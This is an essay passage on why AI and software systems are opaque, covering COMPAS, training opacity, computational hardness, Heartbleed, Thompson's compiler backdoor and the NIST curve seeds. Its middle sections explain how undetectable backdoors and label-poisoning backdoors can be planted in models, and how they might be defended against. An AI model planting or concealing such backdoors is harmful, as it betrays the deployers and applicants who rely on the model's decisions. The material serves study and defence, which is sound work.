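The deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Cofone suggests that buyers ask what the system optimises for, how its errors are distributed across groups, and how the vendor assembled the training data. If the vendor refuses to answer, the buyer should ask what specific harm disclosure would cause. A small bank may have little influence over a large vendor, but it can still choose another product or decide not to buy one.

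A deployer can also test the product on its own records, which requires only scores and outcomes. In New Mexico, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* used four years of a jail's data to examine how accurate and reliable the tool was there. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS four years before the Loomis ruling but had not completed such a study of its own population by then. Northpointe's secrecy does not explain that gap. A deployer that never asked or tested has a much weaker excuse for its ignorance than one whose vendor refused to answer.

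### Is inscrutability always a choice?

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, and that opacity comes from the power of the people who control a system over the people it affects. People build software for a purpose and decide when it is good enough to use. Outsiders can therefore ask what the system was for, what alternatives its makers rejected and how they tested it. They can also compare its inputs with its outputs and with what happened afterwards. Kroll calls it malpractice if the makers cannot answer because they applied a learning algorithm to some data without much thought.

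The Loomis case largely supports Kroll. Some of the most serious objections to using COMPAS there were that its developer had not designed it for sentencing and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin. Neither objection required knowledge of the weights. In Kroll's own example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. A reviewer should reject that model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

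But the reviewer first has to notice that the model is using clothes. This is easy if clothing is one of the inputs, and much harder if a neural network has learned some stand-in for it from many other inputs. More generally, someone can know what a system is for and how well it performs without knowing why it gave a particular output. Suppose the bank's tests show that 80 of every 100 past borrowers with scores near 0.794 failed to repay. That is a good reason to take the score seriously, but the applicant still can't tell whether hers came from her income, her old address or some combination that makes no sense, and she might repay, as the other 20 did.

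Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of machine-learning models are generally difficult to understand. He replies that this too is a choice, because designers could have built something easier to examine, and that detailed explanations often matter less than careful testing. He also maintains that information about design decisions is always available. Unwitting opacity is a plain counterexample, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his own remark that poorly documented development is "remarkably common".

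Kroll is right that choosing an opaque system does not relieve anyone of responsibility for it. The choice was particularly hard to defend for predicting reoffending, since simple models did about as well. Where simple models are much less accurate, an organisation could reasonably choose the opaque system, a less accurate one or none at all. But having had a choice does not make an opaque system any easier to understand.

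## Opacity to every expert: size, training and computational hardness

If a court gave a team of experts full access to the bank's loan model and several years to study it, neither secrecy nor lack of skill would prevent them from understanding it. If they still could not find out something relevant, the model would be absolutely opaque. People usually attribute this kind of opacity to the size of modern systems, the way training produces them, or limits on what any computer can work out. The evidence for these explanations varies a good deal and is weakest for size alone.

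### Size

Boge and Grünke think that physicists understand the software behind the ATLAS simulations at CERN fairly well, despite its million lines of code. Each part implements a physical model that somebody understood before writing the code. Some 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and one set of automatic tests runs for hours every day. The physicists also study how the parts interact. For example, two stages of the simulation can produce the same final state, so the physicists added a procedure that rejects duplicates to avoid counting one event twice.

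Boge and Grünke admit that the documentation is often sloppy and that some sources of error remain hidden. They also suspect that the task is harder for climate scientists, who cannot run controlled experiments and whose models start from more varied assumptions. Still, ATLAS is good evidence that a system can be far too large for one person to understand without being absolutely opaque.

A more mathematical argument counts the paths through a program. If a program has k yes-or-no branches and each is independent of the others, every branch doubles the number of possible paths, so there are 2ᵏ of them. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, take a program of 1,000 lines with one branch every ten lines. That makes k = 100, and

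2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

They estimate that testing every path through a 1,000-line program, which is very short, would take about 10¹³ lifetimes of the universe at one test per second. In an earlier paper, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016), Symons and Horner imagined a "post-human" scientist limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the finite age of the universe. Even if each of this scientist's tests took only as long as light needs to travel one metre, about three billionths of a second, testing every path would still take some 10,000 lifetimes of the universe.

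The formula can overstate the number of paths that a program can follow. If a lending program checks in two places whether the applicant earns more than £30,000, the two branches make four combinations, but no applicant can pass the first check and fail the second. For this reason, Bang, Aydin and Bultan present their own measure as an upper bound in *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*.

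A more serious problem is that a huge number of paths does not make a program hard to understand. For example, a program that works through a scorecard of 100 yes-or-no questions one at a time, with each worth one point, has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but any score it gives is easy to explain. Nobody needs to test each path because a single rule covers them all. Computer scientists use this in model checking, where a program searches a mathematical description of a system for violations of a stated requirement. Symons and Horner themselves report that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states.

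Symons and Horner also argue that no method can completely verify software that has to do arithmetic. Infinitely many different mathematical structures satisfy the usual basic axioms of arithmetic. They say the program must be checked against each structure separately, and since every check takes some time, the verification would never finish. This argument is much less convincing than the path count. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, as when a mathematician proves that the sum of any two even numbers is even without going through the pairs. Symons and Horner reply that a program may contain mistakes, so nobody can take its behaviour in a new case for granted. But someone who proves a general result about the program doesn't take its behaviour for granted either.

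When nobody can find a rule that covers all the paths, people have to rely on samples. If a bank runs 1,000 randomly chosen applications through its software and finds no error, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 similar applications would go wrong. Symons and Horner object that a sample may miss a faulty part of the program, and that such figures describe the behaviour the testers saw, not the program itself. This limitation is acceptable to a bank that only wants to know its ordinary error rate, but it matters far more to somebody looking for a fault that occurs once in a billion applications.

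The number of paths through a neural network can also overstate how much computation the network needs. Boge and Grünke describe a network for finding signs of new particles that had five hidden layers of 300 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, paths through those layers, but only 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 connections between them. Each unit adds up its inputs before passing anything on, so a computer needs one multiplication per connection rather than one per path.

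The more important difference from the ATLAS simulation is that nobody wrote those 360,000 connections to implement a model they already understood. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* treats a system's complexity as depending on both its size and its "format", meaning the kinds of elements it has and how they are related. A scorecard with 100 questions and a network with 100 weights are about the same size, but only the scorecard has parts that a reader can understand individually.

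A model can be too large to understand as a whole even when its format is easy to read. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, and no one could keep a tree with a million branches in mind. An expert could still follow a single application from the first question to the last and say exactly why it failed. Size alone therefore rarely prevents experts with enough time and colleagues from explaining a particular decision, but it makes every other obstacle worse.

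### How the model learned, and what it learned

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of ignorance about a trained network. How-opacity is not knowing how the network changed in response to its training data, and what-opacity is not knowing which features of the data it came to rely on. A similar pair of terms describes what experts can explain when they inspect the network. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced the weights, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output.

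Full access to the weights does not automatically answer either question, and a very small network makes it easier to see why. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant changed jobs in the past year and 0 if she did not, and let x₂ be 1 if she moved house and 0 if she did not. Suppose the network computes

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

An applicant who did neither gets 0. One who did exactly one of these things gets 1, and one who did both gets 2 − 2 = 0. The network has therefore learned to flag people who changed their job or their home but not both. (Boge and Grünke use the same design to introduce neural networks.) No single weight stands for "one but not both", because the pattern depends on how the weights combine. A reader can work out the combination in a minute when there are two inputs, but the task may be beyond anyone when there are 360,000 weights, as it is with the refused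 applicant's score of 0.794.

A reader can fully understand the small network and still know nothing about how it was trained. Doubling all the numbers inside the two brackets and halving the numbers in front of them would leave the output the same for every applicant, so different training runs could end in different weights that do exactly the same thing.

The order of the training data can matter too. Take a model with a single weight w, which is its estimate of how likely any borrower is to repay. After each past borrower, training moves w halfway towards 1 if the borrower repaid and halfway towards 0 if not:

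w_new = w + ½(y − w)

Here y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. If w starts at 0 and the first borrower repaid while the second defaulted, w goes from 0 to ½ and then to ¼. If the order is reversed, w stays at 0 and then rises to ½. Someone who sees only the final value of ¼ cannot reconstruct what happened, because w could also have started at ½ and been updated for a single borrower who defaulted.

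Boge and Grünke make this point about real networks, whose training may involve tens of thousands of passes through the data. They hold that nobody can work back from the final weights to the steps that produced them, and that nobody can check the records either, because the steps run without a researcher directing them. The second claim is too strong, because developers can save the starting weights, the data, its order and intermediate copies of the network, and anyone with all of these can replay the training. If the developer saved none of them, part of the how-opacity comes from missing records, which better record-keeping would have prevented.

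But a replay may not bring much understanding. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code already possess a complete description of the process, and still often cannot say why it unfolds as it does. By "learning opacity" they mean this failure to understand how the weights develop during training. They compare training with complex systems in nature, where a rule can be simple and its consequences very hard to foresee. One of their examples is a formula from population biology:

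xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Ten steps from x₀ = 0.51 lead to about 0.53, while ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. Every step is visible and a patient schoolchild could check it, but hardly anyone could have guessed the results without doing the calculations.

Stein and Raidl find three features of this kind in the training of neural networks. First, the result depends on how developers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task under one scheme for choosing them and failed to learn it under another that differed in a single parameter. Second, the weights influence one another. The standard rule for updating the i-th weight is

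wᵢ_new = wᵢ − ε · gᵢ(w)

where ε sets the size of the step, and gᵢ(w) measures how the error would change if wᵢ changed a little. Since gᵢ depends on the whole set of weights w, every weight helps to determine how every other weight will move next. Third, small changes in the data can have large effects. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

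These experiments are good evidence that experts often cannot predict the outcome of training without running it, but weaker evidence for Stein and Raidl's suggestion that some of the opacity may be irreducible. The three features are probably inseparable from the way networks learn, but researchers could still find a simpler description of their effects. Stein and Raidl hope that researchers will find the right level of detail at which to study training, much as biologists can describe whole populations of predators and prey without following each animal. They also deny that learning opacity comes from any cognitive limitation, which is hard to accept because Laplace's demon could replay any training run and every variation on it. Learning opacity is therefore at most absolute, not fundamental.

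The refused applicant has more reason to ask what the model learned, since that would tell her whether her old address counted against her, while a developer who wants to remove the fault has more reason to ask how the model learned it. Facchini and Termine distinguish the training data, the training procedure and the finished model, any of which can be opaque while the others are clear. The data may be the hardest to recover. Developers often convert them into a form that people can neither read nor convert back. If a system learns from an open environment such as the web, Facchini and Termine consider it practically impossible to establish afterwards which data influenced it.

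### Questions that may be too hard for any computer

Better tools could reduce the opacity that comes from size and training, but computational hardness limits the tools too. A problem is computationally hard if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that even fast computers soon become too slow.

Suppose the applicant asks whether her address was enough to get her refused, whatever else she had put on the form. If the form has 20 other yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to fill them in. A computer can run them all through a small network in moments. With 100 other questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is too many for anyone to try.

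A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but probably no method can do so quickly for every possible network. The argument starts with logical formulas such as

(A or not B) and (B or C)

where each letter stands for the answer to one question on the form. A few units of a network can carry out each "and", "or" and "not". For example, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 when a and b are both 1, and otherwise 0. For any formula, therefore, somebody could build a network that approves an application if the address is good or if the other answers make the formula true. In that network, a bad address guarantees a refusal exactly when no set of answers makes the formula true. A method that quickly answered the applicant's question for every network would also quickly tell, for every formula, whether anything makes it true. That is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly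 in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The same reasoning applies to circuits. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network, preferably a small one, that accounts for some behaviour of the whole. Suppose a network approves an application exactly when the answers make a certain formula true, and the proposed circuit is a fragment so small that it rejects every application. The fragment agrees with the whole network on every application exactly when no set of answers makes the formula true. So a method that could quickly check any proposed circuit against every possible input could also quickly solve the satisfiability problem.

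These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network, including contrived ones that nobody would train. A method could fail on those and still work well on the bank's model. Satisfiability itself is like this, since engineers routinely use programs that solve very large formulas from practical work but get stuck on others. Hardness in this sense also describes how effort grows across a family of problems, so it cannot establish that any one network is beyond understanding. In the example above, whoever built the network from a formula could explain it by writing down the formula.

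The results also concern exact answers, but an expert could get an approximate one by keeping the bad address and filling in the rest of the form at random 10,000 times. If the model rejected every form, the expert could be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 such forms would succeed. A court would probably accept this as showing that the address was decisive, although rare exceptions would remain possible.

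Hardness may also have little to do with some kinds of opacity. Stein and Raidl doubt whether computer scientists' notion of complexity suits the study of learning opacity at all. For explanations and circuits, hardness is a good reason not to expect one tool to explain every network exactly, but it is not a reason to call the loan model absolutely opaque.

### Backdoors that only their maker can find

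Cryptographers need problems that are almost always hard for anyone without the key. Problems that are hard only in the worst case are not enough, because most instances may still be easy to solve. Problems that are almost always hard make it possible to hide something in an actual model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a bank loan as their main example. A bank hires a dishonest company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Snoogle plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. Snoogle could then tell customers, for a fee, which small details to change to guarantee approval, perhaps the last digits of the amount they ask for. The bank can test the model on past applications, but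 it will find nothing wrong because hardly any of them happen to contain the right alteration.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a model that has one from a model that an honest company trained. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ a model from the dishonest one. A test D examines a model and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the difference

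| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time of the test grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power as the designer makes the problem larger. In practice, any test that an inspector could afford to run would accuse honest companies almost exactly as often as dishonest ones.

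Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs cover different models depending on what the inspector is allowed to see.

| What the inspector gets | Models covered | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| The complete model and its training data | Models trained by the random Fourier features method, which learns how to combine a large number of randomly chosen features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
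| The complete model and its training data | Certain networks with a single hidden layer and random weights | Finding a group of points, all linked to one another, that somebody has hidden in a random network |

With black-box access, an inspector without the key cannot find even one application on which the original model and the version with the backdoor disagree. This result covers every kind of classifier, but its guarantee does not extend to an inspector who can look inside the model. The other two results hold even if the company also reveals the random numbers it used in training. They apply to much simpler models than today's large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept. They do not show that every large model could contain a backdoor that survives full inspection.

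Where the proofs apply, they establish a stronger conclusion than the arguments from size and training. Those arguments leave open the possibility that experts who study a large network for years will get lucky or invent a better method. In the cases the proofs cover, experts could succeed only by obtaining the key or by solving a problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on to secure real systems.

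The model is still only relatively opaque, because the engineer who planted the backdoor knows about it. This is about as extreme as relative opacity can be, since no other expert can discover the backdoor by studying the model, however skilled she is and however much time she has. If the engineer destroyed the key and died without telling anyone, the model would become absolutely opaque, even though its weights would be the same.

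This differs from the secrecy around COMPAS. The Wisconsin courts could have learned how the developer weighed the factors if someone had made the company hand over its formula, but handing over the complete model would not reveal Snoogle's backdoor. Investigators might still find the key on a company computer or persuade an employee to talk, since the theorem only covers inspection of the model. For the same reason that inspection would not expose Snoogle, an honest company cannot clear itself by opening its model to inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it might contain a backdoor.

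How well a backdoor can be hidden depends greatly on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour, labels a set of examples according to the rule, and trains the model on them. Kaneko proved that if this training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the rule. The procedure must be able to learn the rule from labelled examples, since it did so for the attacker. If the attacker's model misclassifies at most 5% of the triggering inputs and 5% of the others, the defender can expect to do as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install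 it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. This result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose full-access backdoors are inserted through the random numbers used in training, not through labels. Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Full access to the weights does not provide these examples, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for may be no better off.

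### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may not need to know whether its model contains a backdoor if it can make sure that no backdoor works. In one of several approaches that Goldwasser and colleagues considered, the bank supplies the random numbers and requires the company to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. This would take the company considerably more work than ordinary training, and it suits a bank that is only renting computing power. If the bank also relies on the company's expertise to design the training, there may be no agreed procedure to check.

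The bank could instead train the finished model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive this. Or it could add random noise to each application before scoring it, which would blur the small alterations that activate the backdoor. The bank would need to know roughly how large those alterations are. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design a backdoor that requires larger alterations, and enough noise makes the model useless for honest applicants too.

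Another approach takes advantage of what the bank knows about the right answers. Suppose the true risk is simply twice some number x on the application, and that the model gets this right except at a few secret values. At x = 7, say, it returns 0 where it should return 14. The bank never asks the model about 7 directly. It picks a random number r and computes

model(x + r) − model(r)

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers, studies defences that do not depend on detection. With x = 7 and r = 3.2, the model receives x + r = 10.2 and r = 3.2. It returns 20.4 and 6.4, and their difference, 14, is correct. The customer chooses x but has no control over r, so the numbers that reach the model are very unlikely to be among the secret ones.

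The calculation works because the true rule is linear: the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers. Real credit risk doesn't follow such a simple rule, and a bank that knew this much about the true rule might have little need for a neural network. Where a similar regularity does hold, the bank can protect itself against Snoogle without ever learning whether Snoogle cheated.

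## What computer security shows about systems that experts can read

A bank that buys its model from Snoogle can inspect the model and still find no trace of the backdoor. Ordinary software should be easier to check, because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. Security engineers have long argued about whether to publish how their systems work, and most now favour publishing. Their experience shows that openness helps when experts can read a system, but that it can fail even then.

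### Secret keys instead of secret designs

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. According to the one now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. The only thing that has to stay secret is the key, a word or number that the sender and receiver share and can change whenever they like. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced this to the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used."

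A cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet has 25 usable keys, so anyone who knows how it works can try them all in a few minutes. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, keys, so an attacker who knows every detail of the design still has no practical way of finding the right one.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding a design helps a little, since attackers must first work out what they are attacking, but they object to relying on it. Everyone who builds, repairs or captures a cipher machine can learn its design, and replacing a leaked design is much harder than changing a key. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported faults, so the designers may feel safer than they are.

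Kerckhoffs's principle therefore limits relative opacity to the key, the only part of a system that should need to stay secret. A bank's loan model has no key. If the model works only while applicants don't know that using a sister's address would improve their score, the bank is relying on a hidden design, and a single leak would spoil it. The principle does not help with the bank's other worry, that competitors will copy the model.

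### Three lessons for AI

Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt three habits from computer security. One is to state what a system does not guarantee as carefully as what it does. Security engineers write a threat model, which states what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. The threat model of a messaging app might cover someone who intercepts messages but not someone who picks up the unlocked phone. Ideally, a reader who thinks of a new threat can tell from the document whether the system is meant to protect against it.

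Stated assumptions are also useful when one of them fails. SIKE, a leading candidate for a new standard, was openly built on SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys. When researchers broke SIDH, everyone could therefore see that SIKE was broken too.

Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have worked more on positive guarantees than negative ones. The maker of the loan model might promise a certain error rate on past applicants, and could add that it promises nothing about applicants whose address is out of date. This would have been useful to the woman the bank refused. A complete list of exclusions is harder to write because the developer would have to know where the model is likely to fail, and perhaps nobody knows that for a neural network.

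Another habit is to invite many outsiders to look for faults. Programmers call the reasoning behind it Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Companies pay rewards for reports of flaws, and the American standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through public competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design. One entrant, a digital signature scheme called HAWK, had reached the third round when Anthropic's researchers attacked it with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. As they reported in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the new attack halves HAWK's effective key size. If breaking a scheme used to take 2ⁿ steps, halving the key size brings that down to

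2ⁿᐟ² = √(2ⁿ)

For n = 128, the number of steps would fall from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that experts had missed the weakness in years of review. No production system depended on HAWK, so the competition served its purpose of finding weaknesses before deployment, though later than its organisers would have wanted.

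Outsiders who want to study AI products have a harder time. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this research, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers used to face the same hostility, and some still do.

Computer security also shows that people can rely on a design they will never read. Hardly anyone who types a card number into a website could explain the encryption that protects it. They can rely on it because specialists have spent years trying to break the method, and the makers of browsers and servers have built it in. Hall and colleagues compare this with the certificates and regulations that let people cross a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations. The refused applicant could rely on experts in the same way, provided the experts can find out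 what she needs to know.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In ordinary software, the design is separate from the private data it handles. A bank can publish how its password system works without publishing anybody's password. The two are harder to separate in a trained model, because its behaviour comes largely from its training data. In the longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), Hall and colleagues point out that outsiders learn too little if only the untrained model is published, while publishing the data may expose the people in it. Even the model's weights, or its answers to carefully chosen questions, can reveal some of the data.

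Openness can also make a model work less well, because people who know which measures it relies on may game them. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where a sound cipher works just as well after its designers publish it. They still think disclosing the measures has important benefits, because an outsider who doesn't know what a model optimises for will understand it poorly.

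These differences concern what a developer can safely disclose. A more basic difference is that security experts have traditionally assumed that a competent reader can learn from a design what the system will do, which is only partly true even for software.

### Open code with old faults

OpenSSL is a free software library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt connections. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check the stated length against the actual length of the message. Anyone could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's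 private key.

The faulty version came out in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon each found the flaw, which Codenomicon named Heartbleed, and OpenSSL published a repair on 7 April 2014. The essential part of it was one comparison. The server now discards a message if

claimed length + 19 > actual length

where the 19 allows for three bytes of labels and sixteen of padding. Most programmers would have understood the mistake within minutes of seeing it, and one of OpenSSL's own developers had reviewed the code before accepting it. For two years, though, almost everyone who depended on the library left the reading to someone else. According to Hall and colleagues, the security writer Bruce Schneier has warned that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers repair it promptly.

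A shortage of expert readers cannot fully explain why security flaws go unnoticed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are famous for searching its code for security faults. They had read the code but missed the flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

A flaw in jsrsasign, an open-source library for digital signatures, shows how that can happen. To sign a message with the widely used method ECDSA, a program needs a fresh secret number k. The signature then satisfies

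s · k = h + r · d (mod n)

where d is the signer's private key and s, h, r and n are all public. Anyone who can predict k for one signature can solve the equation for d and forge any signature they like. In a web browser, jsrsasign gets its random numbers from the browser's secure generator. Outside a browser, one file of the library sets up an empty stand-in for the browser. Another file looks there for the secure generator, does not find it, and falls back on an ordinary random function whose output an attacker may be able to work out. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* records the flaw as highly severe. Each file looks reasonable by itself, so a reader has to hold both in mind to see the problem.

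AI systems are changing how much code gets read. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software at first, because flaws are easier to find in source code. He also thinks AI tools will soon find flaws in finished products without the source code, in which case hiding the code would protect even less than it does now. He is less confident that repairs will keep up, since many old devices have nobody to update them.

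### When the source is clean and the program is not

A program called a compiler translates source code into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), to explain how someone could put a backdoor in the executable and leave no trace of it in the source code.

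The trick works because a compiler is itself a program, usually compiled with an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept \v as a name for a control character. The old compiler doesn't recognize \v, so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the new compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace 11 with \v in the source, because the newly compiled compiler recognizes \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler executable includes it in the next one it compiles.

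A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords at login, it also inserts code that accepts one extra password, known only to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the executable, and deletes both rules from the source.
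4. Later, somebody compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, which recognises a compiler and puts both rules back.

An expert could now read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. The backdoor is still in the executables, where someone who studied the machine instructions patiently enough could find it. This makes it much weaker than the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible in some models. But Thompson argued that reading the source cannot protect anyone who relies on tools that other people made.

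Reproducible builds are part of the answer. Developers remove everything that varies from one compilation to the next, such as the date, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several organisations that don't trust one another can then compile the program separately and compare results. A difference would show that someone had tampered with one of the copies.

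If they all use Thompson's compiler, however, they will all get the same backdoor. David A. Wheeler's remedy is to bring in a second, unrelated compiler. Write c(s) for the executable that compiler c makes from source s. Let A be the suspect compiler, a its source code, and T the unrelated compiler. The inspector makes

B = T(a), and then C = B(a)

The bytes of A and B will differ because different compilers produced them. But if A was built from a without tampering, both carry out the instructions in a, so they should turn the same source into the same file, and C should be identical to A(a). If C differs, something other than the published source has probably shaped A. The inspector only has to trust that nobody has planted the same trick in T.

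A bank could try something similar with its loan model by having another firm repeat the training from the same code, data and random numbers. This takes far more computation than compiling a program, and for large models the repeat often gives a different result even when nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over a long training run.

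If the weights match anyway, the bank knows that the model came from the stated data and procedure, and that nobody altered the weights afterwards. For ordinary software, that is most of what an inspector needs, because she can read the source code to see what the program does. But repeating the loan model's training would not explain the score of 0.794. And if somebody had added false examples to the data, the second firm would have reproduced their effect.

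### Where the curves came from

In some cases experts can read every part of a system except the reason for one of its numbers. Many websites prove their identity with elliptic-curve cryptography, which does arithmetic on the points of a curve such as

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a very large prime number and b is a constant that everybody uses. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of these curves, including the popular P-256. It published a 20-byte number, the seed, for each of them, and anyone could check that b came from the seed by way of a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input in a way nobody can practically reverse. The seeds themselves came from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, which, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recalls, gave no explanation for them.

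The worry was that the agency knew of a secret weakness that affects only certain curves. If one curve in N had the weakness, the agency could have found a weak curve by trying about N seeds, then published the seed that produced it as if it were random. The worry was plausible because, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes, the agency had put a backdoor in another standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

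Most specialists were not worried. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, cites in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that the class of weak curves would have to be so large that researchers elsewhere would surely have discovered it in 25 years. But nobody could say where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, the agency employee who picked them in 1997, reportedly remembered hashing a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise." His computer had since been replaced, and none of the phrases he tried gave the right numbers. After Solinas died in early 2023, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the sentence.

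In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its model Claude had taken under half an hour to find the source of the seeds. According to TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), the model set aside the search for phrases and guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary 1990s random-number generator rather than a sentence. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Somebody had started a standard generator called drand48 from the computer's clock and taken 20 bytes at a time until a set gave a suitable curve. The seed of P-256 is the 1,842nd set after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

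The discovery also limits how much the agency could have cheated. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the choice towards a weak curve, but it needed 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda generously supposes that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, which gives

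2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰

or about a billion choices. That is a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's method required. Some details remain unexplained. The procedure that Valsorda reconstructed yields about twice as many valid seeds as were published, and neither he nor Anthropic's researchers found a good reason why the rest are missing.

For more than two decades, no expert known to the public could explain the seeds, and the man who had chosen them misremembered how. Yet the seeds were never absolutely opaque, because many experts could have found the answer if they had made the right guess. An ordinary computer can try several thousand seeds for each second of two years in perhaps a day, and drand48 was a standard tool all along. In 2020, a witness could truthfully have told a court that nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from, but she would have been wrong to add that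 nobody could find out.

The same may not hold for neural networks. The seeds had a short explanation, and anyone could check a guess by comparing 20 bytes. A score of 0.794 may have no short explanation, and researchers have no equally simple way to recognise the right one.

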